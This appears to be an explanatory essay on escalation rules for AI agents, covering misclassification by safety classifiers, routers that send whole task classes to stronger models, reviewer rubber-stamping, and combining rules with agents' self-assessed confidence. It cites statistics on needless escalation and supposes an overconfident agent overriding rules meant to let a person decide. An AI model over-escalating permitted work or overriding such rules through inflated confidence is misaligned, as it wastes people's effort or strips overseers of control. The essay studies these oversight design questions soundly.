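A rule can't work properly if the system puts a task in the wrong class. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that soon after Fable 5 launched, a reporter triggered a switch to another model by asking what protein is. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can also trigger a switch. For approval rules, missing a risky task is worse than flagging a harmless one, because nobody may get the chance to stop a destructive tool that is labeled read-only.

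A class can also be too broad. Fin advises companies against escalating every billing question, because the agent can handle many of them. Broad guidance causes more handovers than companies expect, since most customers accept the offer of a person even if the agent could have solved the problem.

Rules that stand in for difficulty go out of date when the model improves. Suppose a new model raises the success rate for speed improvements from 40% to 85%. Keeping those tasks would now cost 60, but the old rule still escalates them all for 100. The operator may not notice, because the agent never attempts these tasks and so produces no new results. To find out, the operator can let the agent attempt a small sample and have the helper check its work. Fin recommends listing the topics held back from the agent, setting a time to review each one, and making one person responsible for the rules.

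Routers can needlessly escalate whole classes of task even when nobody has written a rule to do so. Kassem and colleagues gave routers simple questions that the weaker model could answer as well as the stronger one. Three routers trained on people's preferences between answers sent 92% to 100% of the simple coding and arithmetic questions to GPT-4o, in effect applying a rule to escalate all code and mathematics. Amazon's commercial router for Anthropic models sent the stronger model only 7% of easy coding problems from the website LeetCode, but 64% of the simple arithmetic questions.

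If the helper is a person, needless handovers can also make the useful ones less effective. An engineer who has to approve all 100 documentation edits will find nothing wrong with 95 of them and may stop reading carefully. If the engineer then misses the errors in the other five, the total cost is 120, compared with 20 if the agent never asks. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections or very fast replies may be signs of rubber-stamping. But an agent that is usually right also gets few rejections, so an operator would need to include some known errors to test whether reviewers are catching mistakes.

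### Combining rules with self-assessment

The simplest combination lets either the rule or the agent trigger an escalation. Klaviyo's *How to configure escalation rules* describes a customer service agent that works this way. The system checks the rules before the agent writes a reply and sends any matching message straight to a person. These rules can add handovers but can't prevent one that the agent's other instructions call for, whereas Fin's rules can do both.

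An agent's confidence should not override a rule that escalates irreversible actions, because the rule exists to let a person decide. When a rule stands in for difficulty, an operator could let a high estimate of success override it, but an overconfident agent would then defeat the rule. An agent that gave itself an 80% chance of success on every speed improvement would escalate none of them, and their cost would rise from 100 to 240. It is safer to allow overrides only after past results have shown that tasks with high estimates do succeed.

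An operator can also limit self-assessment to the classes where it helps most. In the example, the agent could keep all the documentation edits, escalate all the speed improvements, and use its own estimate for the bug fixes. Suppose it escalates 30 bug fixes, of which it would have failed 15. These handovers count for 30 and the five failures it missed count for 20, so the total for all three classes falls from 200 to 170. Using estimates for the documentation edits would be harder to justify, because only one edit in twenty fails and escalating is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the escalated edits would have failed.

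Classes can also help correct the estimates. For instance, a separate adjustment for each kind of decision might fix GPT-5-mini's opposite errors on loans and toxic comments. But each class needs enough past results. If an agent has succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts at a kind of task, its measured success rate of 80% has a standard error of about nine points, so the true rate could easily be below a threshold of 75%.

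Rules also need a default for cases they don't cover. CodeBuddy can ask for approval again if a command looks suspicious, even if the user has permanently approved a similar one. For instance, a developer may have approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version may also write an unexpected file. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default if no approval policy covers it or the approver can't be reached.
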